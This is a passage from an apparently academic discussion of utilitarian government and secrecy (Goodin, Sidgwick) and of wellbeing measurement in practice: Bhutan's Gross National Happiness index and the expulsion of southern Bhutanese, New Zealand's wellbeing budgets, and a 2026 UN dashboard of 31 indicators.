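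He adds that some older hierarchies may have been innocent in a way that a utilitarian one could not be. A lord and his peasants might both have believed that their ranks were natural. Utilitarian rulers cannot believe that about their own rank, because they think a government may change people's attitudes when the results are good enough.

Goodin accepts the insulting name for his view but rejects the secrecy. He argues that people can work out an unannounced general policy from how the government has treated others. Suppose courts sometimes convict an innocent person to calm a mob. Once people notice that innocence does not reliably protect them, they have less reason to obey the law. Goodin also thinks a habit of keeping secrets is harder to hide than any one secret. If each secret has a 5 per cent chance of coming out and causing a scandal, ten secrets have about a 40 per cent chance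 of causing at least one. If a scandal would reduce welfare by 10,000 units through lost trust, even the first secret has to bring a benefit of more than 500 units to be worthwhile.

Goodin concedes that a large enough benefit might make it right to break a rule in secret, but he suggests that even then it may be better to announce the exception and explain it.

Goodin's reasoning makes secret exceptions to a rule unattractive, but it does less to prevent officials from hiding their reasons for the rule. Parents need to know the school-leaving age for the rule to work, but they don't need to know why the ministry chose it. Officials who picked 16 because it produced the most WELLBYs could tell religious parents that they did so out of respect for tradition, and nobody could tell from the rule that this was false.

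De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if consequences decide what is right, secrecy seems to be right sometimes, and that admitting this helps explain how we can accept such a theory while disapproving of some of its implications. Their view is consistent, but if a citizen knows that her minister holds it, she has less reason to trust him when he says he is telling her everything. A constitution can require ministers to publish their reasons, but a minister who agrees with Sidgwick will see this requirement as another rule with possible exceptions.

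### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness

King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan began to speak of Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, and the 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. The Centre for Bhutan Studies then used a national survey in 2010 to build an index of 33 indicators in nine domains. For each indicator, the centre set a threshold that determines whether a person has enough.

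| Domain | One of its indicators, and what counts as enough |
|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction: 19 points out of 25 |
| Health | Healthy days: 26 in the past month |
| Education | Schooling: six years |
| Time use | Sleep: eight hours a night |
| Cultural diversity and resilience | Traditional arts and crafts: one skill |
| Good governance | Political participation: intends to vote and attends one community meeting a year |
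| Community vitality | Safety: not a victim of crime in the past year |
| Ecological diversity and resilience | Responsibility for the environment: feels highly responsible |
| Living standards | Income: one and a half times the poverty line |

Every domain counts for one ninth of the index, so someone had to decide that culture matters as much as health. Life satisfaction makes up a third of its domain, or about 3.7 per cent of the index, while sleep makes up 5.6 per cent. Sleeping seven hours therefore lowers a person's score more than being dissatisfied with life. Following the traditional code of dress and conduct counts for 2.2 per cent, twice as much as believing that one has basic rights such as free speech.

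The centre calls people happy if they have enough in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators. In 2010 about 41 per cent of Bhutanese did. If the line had been at 50 per cent, about 90 per cent would have been happy, and at 77 per cent only about 8 per cent. The index also takes account of how far the others fall short. In 2010, 59.1 per cent of people were not yet happy, and on average they lacked enough in 43.4 per cent of the weighted indicators:

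1 − (0.591 × 0.434) = 0.743

A person who rises from 70 per cent to 90 per cent adds nothing to this figure, because she was already above the line. Leaving out her gain is a judgement about distribution, and a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would reject it.

The survey also includes questions about prayer, meditation and karma. Sen and Williams point out that a state needs institutions to discover what people really want, and that these institutions change what people want. People who answer a questionnaire that gives points for prayer and etiquette also learn from it what a good Bhutanese is supposed to do.

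Many people in southern Bhutan spoke Nepali, and most of them were Hindus in a country with a Buddhist monarchy. A citizenship law of 1985 and a census in 1988 required southerners to prove that they or their families had been living in Bhutan in 1958. In 1989 the government made the northern dress and code of conduct compulsory and removed Nepali from schools. After protests in 1990, soldiers and police arrested and mistreated many southerners, and officials made people sign forms saying they were leaving voluntarily. The government said many of those who left were illegal immigrants. About 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of the population, ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. Most of them later settled in other countries, mainly the United States.

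The expulsions came twenty years before the index, so the index did not cause them. A sincere attempt to maximise happiness would not have led to them either, because anyone who counted the southerners' suffering would have had a powerful reason to let them stay. The government failed to carry out the ideal it was already proclaiming. But the goal of *national* happiness does not specify who belongs to the nation, and in Bhutan the state decided that. The 2010 survey did not include anyone in the camps in Nepal.

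### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

In May 2019 Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government in New Zealand presented what it called a wellbeing budget. It chose five priorities, including mental health, child poverty and a lower-carbon economy, and departments asking for new money had to explain how their proposals would affect wellbeing. The largest change in spending was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health over several years. Part of it paid for counsellors and other support at family doctors' clinics, for people with mild or moderate problems who had often received no help. Several departments also jointly bid for about NZ$320 million to reduce family and sexual violence.

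It is hard to say how much of this the new method caused. The year before, an official inquiry had recommended a large expansion of mental health services, and a government without a wellbeing target might also have paid for one. The government also kept its limits on public debt, so wellbeing affected how it divided the money more than how much it spent. The new services grew more slowly than planned, partly because there were too few trained staff, a problem that would have been just as serious if ministers had justified the spending by its effect on economic output.

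New Zealand's Treasury used a set of indicators with no formula for combining them, and ministers chose the priorities, so the country did not test a welfare target in the strict sense. This approach is closer to what Frey and Stutzer recommend than to what they fear, and voters could and did reject it. The National-led coalition that took office in late 2023 dropped the wellbeing label from its budgets and emphasised economic growth and lower public spending. But it kept the mental health service in doctors' clinics and appointed the country's first minister for mental health.

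A 2020 New Zealand law required every government to state the wellbeing objectives behind its budget. It still applied when a new coalition government presented its first budget in 2024. Parliament had made wellbeing a legal duty but left each government to choose its own objectives, so a Labour minister could aim to reduce child poverty and a National minister to promote growth.

### The United Nations' 31 indicators

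The UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose dashboard Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon support, took inspiration from Bhutan and New Zealand, among other countries. Life satisfaction is one of the 31 indicators in its *Counting What Counts* (2026), and others include household income, healthy life expectancy, biodiversity and unpaid housework.

The group admits that if one indicator improves while another gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall. It therefore recommends that experts develop a few headline figures, but its members could not agree on any, or on how to combine the indicators. The report says that combining indicators always involves value judgements, and it calls the equal weights in indices such as the Human Development Index "essentially arbitrary". In its view, using a statistical procedure to set the weights leaves these judgements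 in place but makes them harder to see.

One of the two headline figures the group discussed is household income adjusted for inequality, but which country ranks higher can depend on how inequality is measured. Suppose average income is $30,000 in country A and $27,000 in country B. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality, A scores 0.40, B scores 0.30 and the reference level is 0.35. One simple adjustment multiplies income by one minus the country's score and divides by one minus the reference level. This gives A about $27,700 and B about $29,100, so B ranks higher. The group also mentions the share of income that goes to the richest 1 per cent. If that share is 10 per cent in A and 12 per cent in B, with a reference level of 11 per cent, the same calculation gives A about $30,300 and B about $26,700, so A ranks higher.

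The group's other option would also subtract something for poor health, a bad environment or other failings, weighted by people's own preferences. Researchers have estimated such weights for health, but not yet for some of the other components.

Several of the indicators currently appear two to four years late, so a government may have lost office before voters see the figures for its time in power. Better-funded statistical offices could fix that practical problem. More money would not fix another limitation the group acknowledges, that torture, forced disappearances and crimes against humanity "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", so it wants legal commitments and human judgement as well as numbers. Bhutan shows why. One proposed indicator is the share of the population who have felt discriminated against in the past year, which leaves out people the government has already driven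 from the country.

When the report came out in May, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) announced that member states would discuss it in the General Assembly and try to agree on a plan. The group wants each country to adapt the dashboard of 31 indicators to its own priorities. This lets parliaments decide what matters, but it also lets a government add indicators on which it expects to do well. Governments that agreed on all 31 indicators would still have to decide which one to put first whenever two of them moved in opposite directions.
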